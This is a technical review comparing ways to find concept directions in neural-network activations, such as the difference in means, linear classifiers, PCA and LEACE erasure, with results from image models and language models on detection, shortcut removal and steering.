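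Besides giving a good description, the pattern can be useful in training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, train networks not to rely on unwanted concepts, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. To do this, they penalise the network along a chosen direction, and they give two arguments for choosing the pattern.

Suppose the rest of the network computes a linear output, r·a + b, from the activation a, and that a moves along the pattern v when the concept changes. Changing the concept by δ then changes the output by δ(r·v), so the output is invariant to the concept exactly when r·v = 0. Making r perpendicular to the filter doesn't guarantee this, because r·v can still take any value.

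If r = (0.8, 1) in the two-entry example, r is perpendicular to the filter (1, −0.8), so every sensitivity score along the filter is zero. Yet the output rises by 1.6 on average when the concept appears, because the concept raises the first entry by 2. A sensitivity test with the filter would miss this effect, but a test with the pattern would detect it. The earlier noise-cancelling example showed the opposite error, a positive sensitivity for an output that didn't depend on the concept.

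Real networks aren't linear, so for them the argument holds only for small changes, over which the gradient stays roughly constant.

The second argument is about erasure, or removing a concept from the activations so that no linear classifier can find it. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when all groups have the same mean. The proof uses the convexity of the usual training losses, including the logistic loss. For such losses, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's mean. If the means are equal, no linear score can therefore do better than giving every example the same score. If they differ, logistic regression can use the difference to lower its loss. All the information that a linear classifier can learn from in this way is therefore in the means or, for two groups, in Δ.

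Removing one direction from an activation takes the form

a′ = a − (g·a) d, with g·d = 1

The vector g determines how much to subtract, and d determines the direction. Fel and colleagues show that, whatever g is, the means become equal only if d points along Δ.

Projecting out the filter is therefore not enough. In the example, the group means move closer together but still differ by about (0.78, 0.98), so a newly trained probe would be right 68% of the time. Projecting out Δ leaves only the second entry, on which the groups don't differ, so accuracy drops to 50%.

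Belrose and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale in the language model BERT, where the concept was part of speech, with 18 categories. They compared their method with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out its weights. Their method removed 17 dimensions. After 20 rounds, iterative nullspace projection had removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

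That method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), sets d to the pattern and g proportional to the filter, so it subtracts the pattern in proportion to the filter's output. In the example, with activations centred on zero, LEACE replaces the first entry with 0.8 times the second, which is the best guess of the first entry that can be made without information about the concept. An ordinary projection along Δ would set the first entry to zero. Both erase the concept, but the average squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for the projection. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear erasure changes the activations less on average.

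The smaller change makes a large practical difference. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A method that uses an ordinary projection raised it to 3.24, and erasing random directions had no measurable effect. LEACE and the projection method remove the same linear information, so much of the extra damage must come from losing other information. A researcher who used only the ordinary projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

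Erasing the pattern removes only what a linear classifier can use. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to a middle layer of DINOv2, an image network, to remove the background while the network was still training. A newly trained linear probe then scored a random picture with the concept above one without it 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A non-linear probe did so more than 98% of the time. The two groups of pictures now had equal means, but their covariances still differed.

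### Continuum regression joins the two directions

Fel and colleagues also use continuum regression, mentioned earlier, to place the filter and the pattern on a single path. For any direction v of length 1, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between the scores along v and the concept label, and let V(v) be the total variance of the activations along v. Continuum regression maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

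where γ is a number the user chooses. At γ = 0, only the correlation counts and the answer is the filter. When γ is very large, variance dominates and the answer approaches the first principal component.

The difference in means is the answer at γ = 1. With equally large groups, the squared correlation is

R²(v) = (v·Δ)² / (4V(v))

Multiplying by V(v) leaves (v·Δ)²/4, which is largest when v points along Δ. So the difference in means is the direction that best combines predicting the label with accounting for much of the activations' variance.

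In the two-entry example, the filter has an R² of 0.74 and a variance of 0.83, while the pattern has an R² of 0.50 and a variance of 2. As γ grows past 1, the direction rotates past Δ and approaches the principal component, which is 29 degrees from Δ and has an R² of 0.31.

From γ = 0 to γ = 1, this path runs through the same directions as ridge regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives a solution proportional to (C + λI)⁻¹Δ, with

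λ = γV(v) / (1 − γ)

This goes from zero at the filter to infinity at the pattern, and λ = 1 in the example corresponds to γ ≈ 0.43. Björkström and Sundberg (1999), in *A Generalized View on Continuum Regression*, proved more generally that maximising any function of the correlation and the variance gives the direction of some ridge regression. So a new criterion that trades accuracy against variance only chooses another point on the same path, which continues past the pattern with negative values of λ.

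Fel and colleagues tested directions along the whole path on pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training pictures, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. The researchers trained classifiers on fixed DINOv2 activations and penalised their sensitivity to the background along each direction in turn. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With the filter, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one. It rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell.

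The poor result at the filter end fits the invariance argument, but that argument singles out the exact pattern, and directions somewhat past it worked just as well. For the non-linear classifier, γ = 1.5 was about 1.5 points better than the difference in means. Fel and colleagues suggest that a penalty works best along directions with a lot of variance, because a classifier would otherwise use those directions. The test covers one dataset and one network, so the range from 1 to 2 may not carry over to others.

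### When something else varies with the concept

The difference in means equals the true pattern if the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used for the estimate, which is the assumption Fel and colleagues state. A weaker condition is enough, namely that every other feature has the same average in both groups. When a feature is more common in one group, the difference in means also includes that feature's pattern.

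Suppose stripes raise the first entry of an activation by 1, and a bright picture raises the second entry by 1. If half the pictures in each group are bright, Δ is (1, 0), which is correct. If 80% of the striped pictures are bright but only 20% of the reference pictures are, then

Δ = (1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.2) × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6)

This direction is 31 degrees from the stripe direction. Adding a million more pictures with the same imbalance would give the same direction, only more precisely.

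A filter can reduce the influence of a correlated feature or greatly increase it, depending on how noisy the concept's own signal is. Suppose brightness has a variance of 0.16 within each group. If the first entry, which signals stripes, has noise of variance 0.04, the filter is (25, 3.75), only 9 degrees from the stripe direction. If that noise has variance 1, the filter is (1, 3.75) and the error is 75 degrees, because brightness is then the more reliable clue to the label.

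A feature with a large effect on the activations can skew the difference in means even when it is only slightly imbalanced between the groups. If bright pictures raised the second entry by 20 instead of 1, then 55% bright pictures in one group and 45% in the other would give Δ = (1, 2), an error of 63 degrees. Haufe and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings, where a strong artefact with a weak link to the task can outweigh the brain signal. They suggest checking the correlation between each channel and the label as well as the covariance, since correlation doesn't depend on the size of the signal.

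Even so, the difference in means has the advantage of giving weight only to entries whose averages differ between the groups, so every entry it weights is at least associated with the label. A filter can also give large weights to entries that have no connection with the concept, as in the two-entry example with correlated noise.

The best protection is to choose data in which the assumption holds. Fel and colleagues estimated their background direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background. Both groups contained the same birds, so the birds couldn't contribute to the difference. If such pairs aren't available but the other feature is labelled, regressing the activations on both labels separates the two effects. In the brightness example, this gives (1, 0) for stripes whatever the imbalance, as long as some striped pictures are dark and some plain ones are bright.

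Some features can't be separated from the concept in this way. Haufe and colleagues note that two brain processes may occur together because of how the brain works or because of how the experimenter chose the stimuli, and that it's impossible to tell which from the recordings alone. Stripes, for instance, always have edges, so a pair of pictures chosen to differ only in their stripes will also differ in their edges. The difference in means will include both, and the researcher has to decide whether edges count as part of the concept.

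## Which method recovers a concept direction that is known in advance?

Nobody knows the true direction for stripes in GoogLeNet, so researchers can't check a stripe probe against it. Instead, they test methods on concepts they control, either by adding the concept to images or by building artificial activations around a direction they choose. They then check how close a method comes to the right direction.

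### Timestamps, brightness and synthetic birds

Pahde and colleagues compared the difference in means with four trained classifiers: a linear SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty). They tested all five methods in three image networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on three sets of pictures.

The first set contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which the networks learned to diagnose. The researchers printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures and on no others, so a network could learn to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. The second contains 12,611 hand radiographs in five age groups, and the researchers brightened 20% of the pictures from one group. The third contains synthetic birds in ten classes. Every bird in a class shares one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and its other parts are random, so only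 the shared part identifies the class.

To find the true direction, the researchers ran the same picture through the network with and without the concept and subtracted the activations:

δᵢ = a(xᵢ with concept) − a(xᵢ without concept)

Nothing else in the picture changes, so δᵢ is the movement the concept causes. In the bird pictures, a random alternative replaces the shared part, so δᵢ compares a yellow beak with some other beak rather than a missing one. A method's *alignment* is the average cosine similarity between its direction and δᵢ across all the pictures.

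Alignment usually can't reach 1, because adding a timestamp moves the activations somewhat differently in each picture, so no single direction can match every δᵢ. If the δᵢ of two pictures typically have a cosine of 0.25, the best possible alignment over many pictures is √0.25, or 0.5. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than their raw scores.

Pahde and colleagues also measured separability, the chance that a random picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. The difference in means had better alignment than the SVM at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 on all three sets of pictures, but the SVM generally separated the groups better. The other classifiers and networks showed the same trend. So in real networks too, the method that detected the concept better recovered its direction less accurately, as the theory predicts when activations vary unequally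 in different directions.

For the timestamp, the difference in means gave its largest weights mostly to neurons that respond to timestamps, while all four classifiers also gave some of their largest weights to neurons that respond to unrelated features.

Differences in scale between activation entries explain some of the gap. On the last convolutional layer, Pahde and colleagues tried centring the entries, dividing each by its maximum, and doing both. Scaling improved the classifiers' alignment, but the difference in means still aligned better. This makes sense because scaling gives the entries similar ranges but leaves their correlations, which alone can turn a filter away from the pattern, as in the earlier two-entry example.

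### What a wrong direction costs

The synthetic birds can also be used to check TCAV. Each class depends on its shared part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5, the value for no consistent effect. Pahde and colleagues measured the distance from 0.5 at the last convolutional layer and averaged it over the ten classes. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference in means reached the maximum distance, but the classifiers did not. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Sensitivity in that model was positive across the whole 7 × 7 grid of image positions, so noise from irrelevant positions had less effect.

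This measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that gave every picture a negative sensitivity would get a perfect score, even though the part helps the network recognise the class. Sign errors did occur. For one wing concept in VGG16, noise in the SVM's direction outweighed the wing's positive contribution and made the total negative.

A more practical test is to use each method's direction to remove a shortcut. The networks had learned to use the timestamp or the brightness, and the researchers trained them for ten more epochs with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along that direction. They then measured accuracy on clean pictures and on altered pictures, which all had the timestamp or the extra brightness. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "best classifier" is whichever of the four did best on the altered pictures.

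| Network and pictures | Clean, before | Clean, difference in means | Altered, before | Altered, best classifier | Altered, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, radiographs | 78 | 78 | 50 | 70 (SVM) | 75 |
| VGG16, skin | 82 | 80 | 28 | 37 (logistic) | 69 |
| ResNet18, radiographs | 76 | 75 | 48 | 74 (logistic) | 67 |
| ResNet18, skin | 84 | 76 | 54 | 60 (logistic) | 73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, radiographs | 79 | 74 | 46 | 50 (SVM) | 61 |
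| EfficientNet-B0, skin | 87 | 86 | 55 | 55 (lasso, ridge) | 61 |

The difference in means beat the best of the four classifiers in five of the six cases, even though choosing the best one after seeing the results favours the classifiers. The gap was largest for VGG16 on the skin pictures. Before the correction, a method that traces a prediction back to the pixels attributed 62% of it to the timestamp. Correcting with the difference in means cut this share to 26%, while correcting with the classifiers cut it only to 54–60%.

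The exception is ResNet18 on the radiographs. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the brightness direction there, which seems plausible because all the brightened training pictures came from one age group. Elsewhere, the difference in means also lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin pictures by 8 points and left EfficientNet-B0 at 61% on altered pictures, so the shortcut was still reducing accuracy.

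Results were less clear for a shortcut already present in the data, the band-aids in some of the skin photographs. In VGG16, accuracy on pictures with an added band-aid was 79% after correction with the difference in means and 78% with the best classifiers. In ResNet18, every method gave 79%. In EfficientNet-B0, the difference in means gave 79%, down from 82% before correction. Band-aids had little effect on ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 even before correction, and the researchers had to cut the added band-aids out of other photographs automatically, which they say is error-prone.

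### Does the definition of truth decide the winner?

There is an obvious objection to the alignment test. The average of the δᵢ is

average of δᵢ = (mean activation with concept) − (mean activation without concept)

which is the difference in means of the paired pictures. If a researcher fits the probes to these same pairs, the difference in means is the average of the very vectors used to score it. Almost nothing can then beat it. A slightly better direction may exist, but only because alignment counts every picture equally while the average gives more weight to pictures with a long δᵢ. With new pictures the advantage is smaller, but the difference in means still has the right target and a classifier usually doesn't.

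The objection is right that this definition of the true direction makes the ranking on alignment almost inevitable. But the definition isn't arbitrary. Each pair changes only the concept, and it's hard to think of a better definition for someone who wants to know how activations move when a timestamp appears. The test therefore measures how well a direction describes that movement, though it can't show that the difference in means is better for anything else. It also shows that the classifiers' directions were worse in real networks, which the theory doesn't guarantee because filter and pattern can coincide.

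The accuracies in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on δᵢ. Pahde and colleagues also recalculated the TCAV score along δᵢ after each correction. This score is supposedly biased towards the difference in means, but it wasn't always better for that method. For VGG16 and the timestamp, it was 0.10 from neutral after correction with the difference in means and 0.07 after correction with logistic regression, each with a standard error of 0.02. Yet accuracy on the stamped pictures was 69% with the difference in means and 37% with logistic regression. The TCAV score counts only signs, so it can be almost neutral while a large effect remains.

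### Waterbirds: judging a direction by its result

Directions were also evaluated by their results in the Waterbirds comparison described earlier. Accuracy rose as the penalised direction moved from the filter towards the difference in means. The filter reached about 61% to 63%, which was worse than an ordinary logistic probe. Related experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also on fixed activations, reached more than 94% with the difference in means.

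This supports the pattern, but two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. The first is sample size. Fel and colleagues estimated the directions from 512 validation images. The filter requires the inverse of the activations' 384 × 384 covariance matrix, and 512 images are too few to estimate this inverse well. Some of the filter's failure may therefore be sampling error, which more images could reduce.

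The second is the strength of the penalty. The researchers multiplied the sensitivity along v by the activation's own component along v and squared the result. For a linear classifier with weights r, the average penalty is

(r·v)² × average of (v·a)²

With centred activations, the second factor is the variance along v. Filters tend to point along directions with little variance, so they produce a weaker penalty at the same setting. In the two-entry example, the variance is 0.83 along the filter and 2 along the pattern, so the filter's penalty is 2.4 times weaker. Some of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from a stronger penalty, unless the setting was adjusted for each direction. The shortcut-removal test by Pahde and colleagues avoids this problem because its penalty doesn't include the activation's component along v, and they chose the penalty's strength separately for each method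 on validation data.

### Planting a direction in artificial activations

Another way to answer the objection is to define the truth without subtracting any activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* does this with artificial activations of the form

a = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + … + βₘvₘ

The vector v₀ is the concept direction, and the other vectors are background features. Only a few background features, chosen at random, are active in any one example. The average strength α is higher by a gap g in concept examples than in reference examples. A method succeeds if its direction has a high cosine similarity with v₀.

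The researchers ran 6,000 simulations with 400 pairs of examples in each. They varied the number of dimensions from 512 to 5,120, the number of active background features from 20 to 120, and g from 0.2 to 1.8. For each run, they calculated the difference in means v and a signal-to-noise ratio:

S = ‖v‖² / T

Here T is the variance of each activation entry within each group, summed over all entries and both groups. S had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and v₀. Among runs with the same background structure, the median correlation was 0.92, so the result doesn't come from mixing easy and hard set-ups.

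A short calculation explains why the correlation is so high. If all the examples are independent, the difference in means from n pairs is gv₀ plus random error, and the squared length of that error is about T/n. It follows that

cos²(v, v₀) ≈ 1 − 1/(nS)

With n fixed at 400, S alone nearly determines how well the difference in means recovers v₀. With 80 active background features, the cosine should be roughly 0.6 at the largest gap and only 0.1 at the smallest, so 400 pairs can be too few. The error comes entirely from sampling, and more pairs would remove it.

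The simulations therefore show how precisely the difference in means estimates its target, but not whether another method has a better target, because they include no other method. The objection also still partly applies, because only α differs between the groups on average, so the expected difference in means is gv₀ by construction. And when the background features are numerous and point in random directions, the noise is nearly the same in all directions, so a filter would have almost the same target. Correlated noise would be a harder test.

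### Why did another study find that the methods agree?

Wenkmann and Garreau seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fitted probes by logistic regression, hinge loss and difference in means in models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. They describe the resulting directions as very similar across methods, but say that methods are difficult to compare when the ground truth is unknown.

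They mainly measure how much each method's direction varies between samples. This variance falls at a similar rate for all the methods, but the methods may still approach different directions. To support the claim that the methods agree, they cite earlier work, including a proof by Soudry and colleagues that logistic regression can converge to the SVM's direction. That proof compares only those two classifiers and doesn't cover the difference in means.

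Regularisation could produce real agreement. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse logistic regression with a ridge penalty λ, a fixed number n of concept examples and ever more reference examples. One of the equations in their proof can be rearranged to give the limiting weight vector:

w = (n/λ) × (mean of concept examples − weighted mean of reference examples)

Reference examples that look more like the concept get more weight. Under a strong penalty, these weights are nearly equal, so the direction is again close to the difference in means. If the reference activations follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the equation becomes

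(Σ + (λ/n)I) w = difference in means

This is the same one-parameter family as before, with λ/n as the effective penalty. But n now counts only the concept examples, so adding reference examples doesn't weaken the penalty. With 50 concept examples and λ = 1, the effective penalty stays at 0.02 no matter how many random photographs the researcher adds.

How strong a penalty of 0.02 is depends on the scale of the activations. If the reference examples have the same noise as the two-entry example, where each entry has variance 1, the probe ends up 38 degrees from the pattern, almost as far as the pure filter. If all activations were a tenth as large, each variance would be 0.01 and the angle would be only 15 degrees. Whether the methods agree can therefore depend on the network. Wenkmann and Garreau varied both the penalty and the scaling in their experiments on tables, but they measured the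 effect on variance, not on agreement between methods.

The theory doesn't show that the hinge-loss classifier agrees with the others. Its loss is an average over all the examples, so the share from the fixed set of concept examples falls to zero as reference examples are added. A zero weight vector, which has no direction, then minimises the limiting formula.

A shortage of data could also make the methods look alike. Each probe used between 10 and 300 reference examples, too few to learn how the thousands of entries in a language model's activation vary together. A regularised classifier may therefore stay close to the difference in means. With enough data to estimate the covariance, the methods could differ more.

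The choice of metric also matters, because two methods can have a high cosine with each other while one recovers the concept much better. Schmalwasser and colleagues found average cosines of 0.81 to 0.90 between the SVM and the difference in means. That is "very similar" by the standard of random directions, but it still allows a real difference. Suppose the difference in means has a cosine of 0.50 with the true concept direction and 0.85 with the SVM. If the part of the SVM's direction orthogonal to the difference in means is also orthogonal to the true direction, the SVM's cosine with the true direction is 0.43. In the worst case, it is slightly below zero.

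These explanations are compatible, and the two papers don't show how much each contributes. Pahde and colleagues had known directions and showed that scaling explains only part of the gap, but didn't report how alignment changes with the strength of the penalty. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the penalty but had no known direction to compare with. This could be tested directly on the timestamp pictures by fitting logistic regression with a range of penalties, with and without scaling, and measuring the cosine of its direction with both the difference in means and the true direction. If regularisation is the main reason for the agreement, both cosines should rise as the penalty gets stronger.

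## Which method works best in language models?

In image networks, trained classifiers were better at detecting concepts and the difference in means was better at describing them. Results are similar in language models, where a logistic probe with a tuned penalty is the best-supported method for detecting concepts and the difference in means works better for steering. On new kinds of data, the choice of training examples seems to matter more than the choice of method.

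### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an influential early study, compared three probes for whether a statement is true: logistic regression, the difference in means and contrast-consistent search. It ran simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and fitted the probes to the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. On kinds of statements the probes weren't trained on, the difference in means was less accurate than the other two in the smallest model and about as accurate in the two larger ones.

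They then had the two larger models label Spanish translations as true or false, adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means the labels didn't change, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. The probes were trained on statements about cities or the sizes of numbers, so the translations were a new topic. The table averages the effects over four training sets.

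| Model | Change | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | False to true | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 13 billion | True to false | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 70 billion | False to true | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 70 billion | True to false | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Marks and Tegmark concluded that the difference in means finds directions with more causal influence on the output than the other methods they tested. Its advantage is clear in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the methods perform almost equally in the larger one, and the results have no error bars.

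The way they scaled the directions also favoured the difference in means. They made each vector just long enough that, by the probe's own score, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w, and with Δ as the difference in means, that vector is

θ = (w·Δ / ‖w‖²) w

This is the projection of Δ onto w, so its length is the length of Δ times the cosine between the two directions. The logistic vector is therefore always shorter than the difference in means, and half as long if the cosine is 0.5. Some of the gap in the 13-billion-parameter model could come from intervening with a shorter vector.

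A direction can also change the labels without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether its last word was probable. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means from this text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the translations. True translations tend to be probable text (the correlation was 0.95), so it is hard to distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction with this test.

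### Detecting a concept in similar data

Later comparisons cover many more concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. All the methods used the same examples and layers, and the researchers tuned each method separately. They measured AUROC, the separability score from the image tests, which is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

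The difference in means averaged 0.942 and a logistic probe 0.940, a gap that is not statistically significant. PCA of paired differences scored 0.712. The methods' ranking hardly changed when only about 1% of the test texts contained the concept.

This test may be too easy to separate the better methods. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so a probe could partly learn to tell the two writers apart. The test set included some harder texts by GPT-4o-mini that used a related word in a different sense, which should have exposed probes that relied only on the writer.

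Gao and colleagues found a clearer gap with human-written texts. They tested RAPTOR, their logistic probe with a tuned penalty, on six datasets in six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The methods shared the same activations and the same five random splits, and validation accuracy picked the best layer for each method. At that layer, average accuracy was:

- 86.6% for RAPTOR
- 83.6% for logistic regression with a preset penalty
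- 82.7% for the difference in means

RAPTOR beat the difference in means in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on statements about cities, where both methods scored about 99%. The largest gap was 8 points, for sarcasm in the smallest model. A lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance in how the data were split.

Most of logistic regression's lead over the difference in means comes from tuning its penalty. With a preset penalty, it was less than 1 point ahead on average, and on one of the six datasets it was behind in every model. Results for logistic regression are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how they chose the penalty.

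The threshold may explain part of the gap too. Gao and colleagues put the threshold for the difference in means halfway between the two group means, while logistic regression fits its threshold to the data. A fitted threshold might have made the difference in means more accurate without changing its direction. AUROC avoids this issue because it doesn't use a threshold.

A third comparison, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026), used AUROC and still found a gap between methods on one of its two datasets. It tested probes that tell rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information, in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The training sets had 3,200 examples from Twitter and 384 from Reddit. At each layer, all the probes used the same activations, reduced to their 64 main directions of variation. On the Twitter data, logistic regression and a hinge-loss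 classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for the difference in means. On the Reddit data, the two classifiers were only slightly better than the difference in means.

A tuned classifier is therefore the safer choice for detection, though the benefit depends on the dataset. PCA is harder to recommend. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compared PCA with the difference in means for recognising correct computer programs. The comparison used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140). The probe had to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Both methods used the same pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and the layer for each was chosen using a validation set.

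The difference in means generally did better than PCA, but by varying amounts. In one matched comparison on BigCodeBench, it scored 69% to 72%, depending on the model, and PCA scored 61% to 66%. The lead was 5 to 8 points in every model, while scores typically varied by 3 to 6 points between folds of the data. On HumanEval, the choice of method explained only 3% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 14% on BigCodeBench. The researchers centred the paired differences before running PCA, which removes the signal unless the order of subtraction varies. They did not test logistic regression.

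A probe that detects a concept well may still point in a different direction when refitted. For 18 of the 36 combinations, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the examples each time, and calculated the average cosine between the directions. Averaged over layers, the median was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for logistic regression with a preset penalty. The difference in means was more stable on average than either. At each method's most stable layer, the cosines for RAPTOR and the difference in means both rounded to 1.00. Any two refits shared about 80% of their examples, so cosines between probes fitted to entirely separate samples would be lower.

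### When two probes score alike but rank inputs differently

Yao and colleagues also compared the directions. The logistic and hinge-loss directions had a cosine close to 1 at every layer. The difference in means had a lower cosine with both, mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter data and about 0.5 on the Reddit data. This fits the theory that the trained classifiers have similar targets and the difference in means has a different one. It is also evidence against the grouping in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which classes the SVM and the difference in means as "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression as "statistics-based".

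On the Reddit data, the difference in means and the classifiers had similar AUROCs but ranked the questions quite differently, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in the middle and later layers. The lists of the 20% of questions that each probe scored as most rhetorical had an overlap of about 0.25 (the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either). With 484 test questions, each list has 97 entries, so the two lists shared about 39, while two random lists would share about 19. The probes agreed more on the least rhetorical questions, with about two thirds of each list in common.

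AUROC doesn't measure this kind of disagreement because it doesn't depend on the order within each group. If a mocking tone and a surrounding argument are equally reliable clues that a question is rhetorical, a probe that uses only tone and a probe that uses only argument will have the same AUROC, but the question ranked first by one may be ranked in the middle by the other. Someone who uses a probe to choose which texts to read first could therefore get mostly different texts from two equally accurate probes.

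Changing the training data has a larger effect than changing the method. Yao and colleagues scored the Reddit questions with two difference-in-means directions, one computed from Reddit data and the other from Twitter data. The question that ranked first with the Twitter direction ranked 230th with the Reddit direction. The Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments built around a question, and the Twitter direction to short, snappy retorts. The average length in the top 1% was 189 tokens (words or word fragments) with the Reddit direction and 126 with the Twitter direction. One of the top three with the Twitter direction was a real request for information, which suggests that this direction partly detects the form of a question rather than its purpose.

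### Detecting a concept in new kinds of data

No method is clearly best when the test data differ from the training data. In Yao and colleagues' study, probes trained on one site and tested on the other had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 with every method. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons with each of Marks and Tegmark's three methods were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

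Those number comparisons included both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. A feature that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other no longer helps a probe predict truth, so adding opposites removes a spurious correlation that changing the training method might leave in place.

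The study of code correctness measured the effect of the data directly. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% for directions from the same benchmark, 35% for directions from another set of programming tasks and 22% for directions from artificial tasks. The source of the data explained 75% of the variance in accuracy, while the method, the prompt wording and the position of the activation in the text together explained 16%. On HumanEval, the source explained only 18%, and the other three factors together explained 42%.

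Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to improve the data by inserting a single bug into each correct program, so that the two programs in a pair differed only in the fault. This is the kind of control that worked well for birds on different backgrounds, but here it didn't help:

| Test | Difference in means | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, new pairs of the same kind | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| BigCodeBench, best of four programs | 19.6% | 20.0% |
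| HumanEval, new pairs of the same kind | 71.6% | 65.1% |
| HumanEval, best of four programs | 47.6% | 46.1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the pairs and 25% on the choice of four. On BigCodeBench, both methods recognised the inserted bugs but did worse than guessing on ordinary wrong programs. The researchers concluded that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging independent attempts. Part of the drop came from using the pairs to choose the layer. Choosing it on BigCodeBench instead raised the score for the difference in means to 32.9%, still well below the 56.7% it averaged when it was also fitted there. The difference that a closely matched pair isolates may be narrower than the concept the researcher has in mind.

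### Do common probes find truth at all?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that common linear classifiers don't capture a reliable truth direction that carries over to new data. They tested 16 open models and report that common probes sometimes did worse than simply asking the model.

The first assumption is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. A model may have no information either way about a statement such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because both names are invented. A probe with two labels must still classify it as true or false. In principle, a single axis could have a middle zone for such statements, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show a case in which the difference-in-means probe gave them scores that counted as confidently true or false.

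The second assumption is that the labels match what the model has learned. Researchers label statements by looking up the facts, but the model may have learned something false or never have encountered the subject. The probe then learns to predict labels that may differ from the model's own information. A score of 0.5 may mean that the probe can't separate such cases, not that the model is uncertain.

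The third is that the last token contains the whole signal. In "Boston is in the US", the claim is complete before the full stop, which may not carry the relevant information. Evidence from other concepts shows that the best position varies. Yao and colleagues got steadier results from the last token than from an average over all tokens. For code on BigCodeBench, one set-up of the difference in means scored 71% to 77% with an average over the program and 48% to 54% with the last token, but on HumanEval the last token was better.

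Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method, sAwMIL, trains three linear SVMs, one each for true, false and neither. It picks out the informative tokens and uses conformal prediction to flag uncertain predictions. This deals with the first and third problems but only partly with the second, because the SVMs still learn from human labels.

Their argument is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's results, which come from simple statements whose truth or falsity the models had very probably learned. Marks and Tegmark also note that they can't separate truth from related features such as "commonly believed". A direction can work well on familiar statements and still fail on statements about invented names or obscure facts. Replacing logistic regression with the difference in means wouldn't solve this, because both methods use the same two labels.

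### Steering the output

AxBench also compared the methods at steering, where they no longer tied. Wu and colleagues scaled the directions to length 1, which avoids the unequal lengths in the LLaMA-2 experiment. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and tested it on five others. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

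| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

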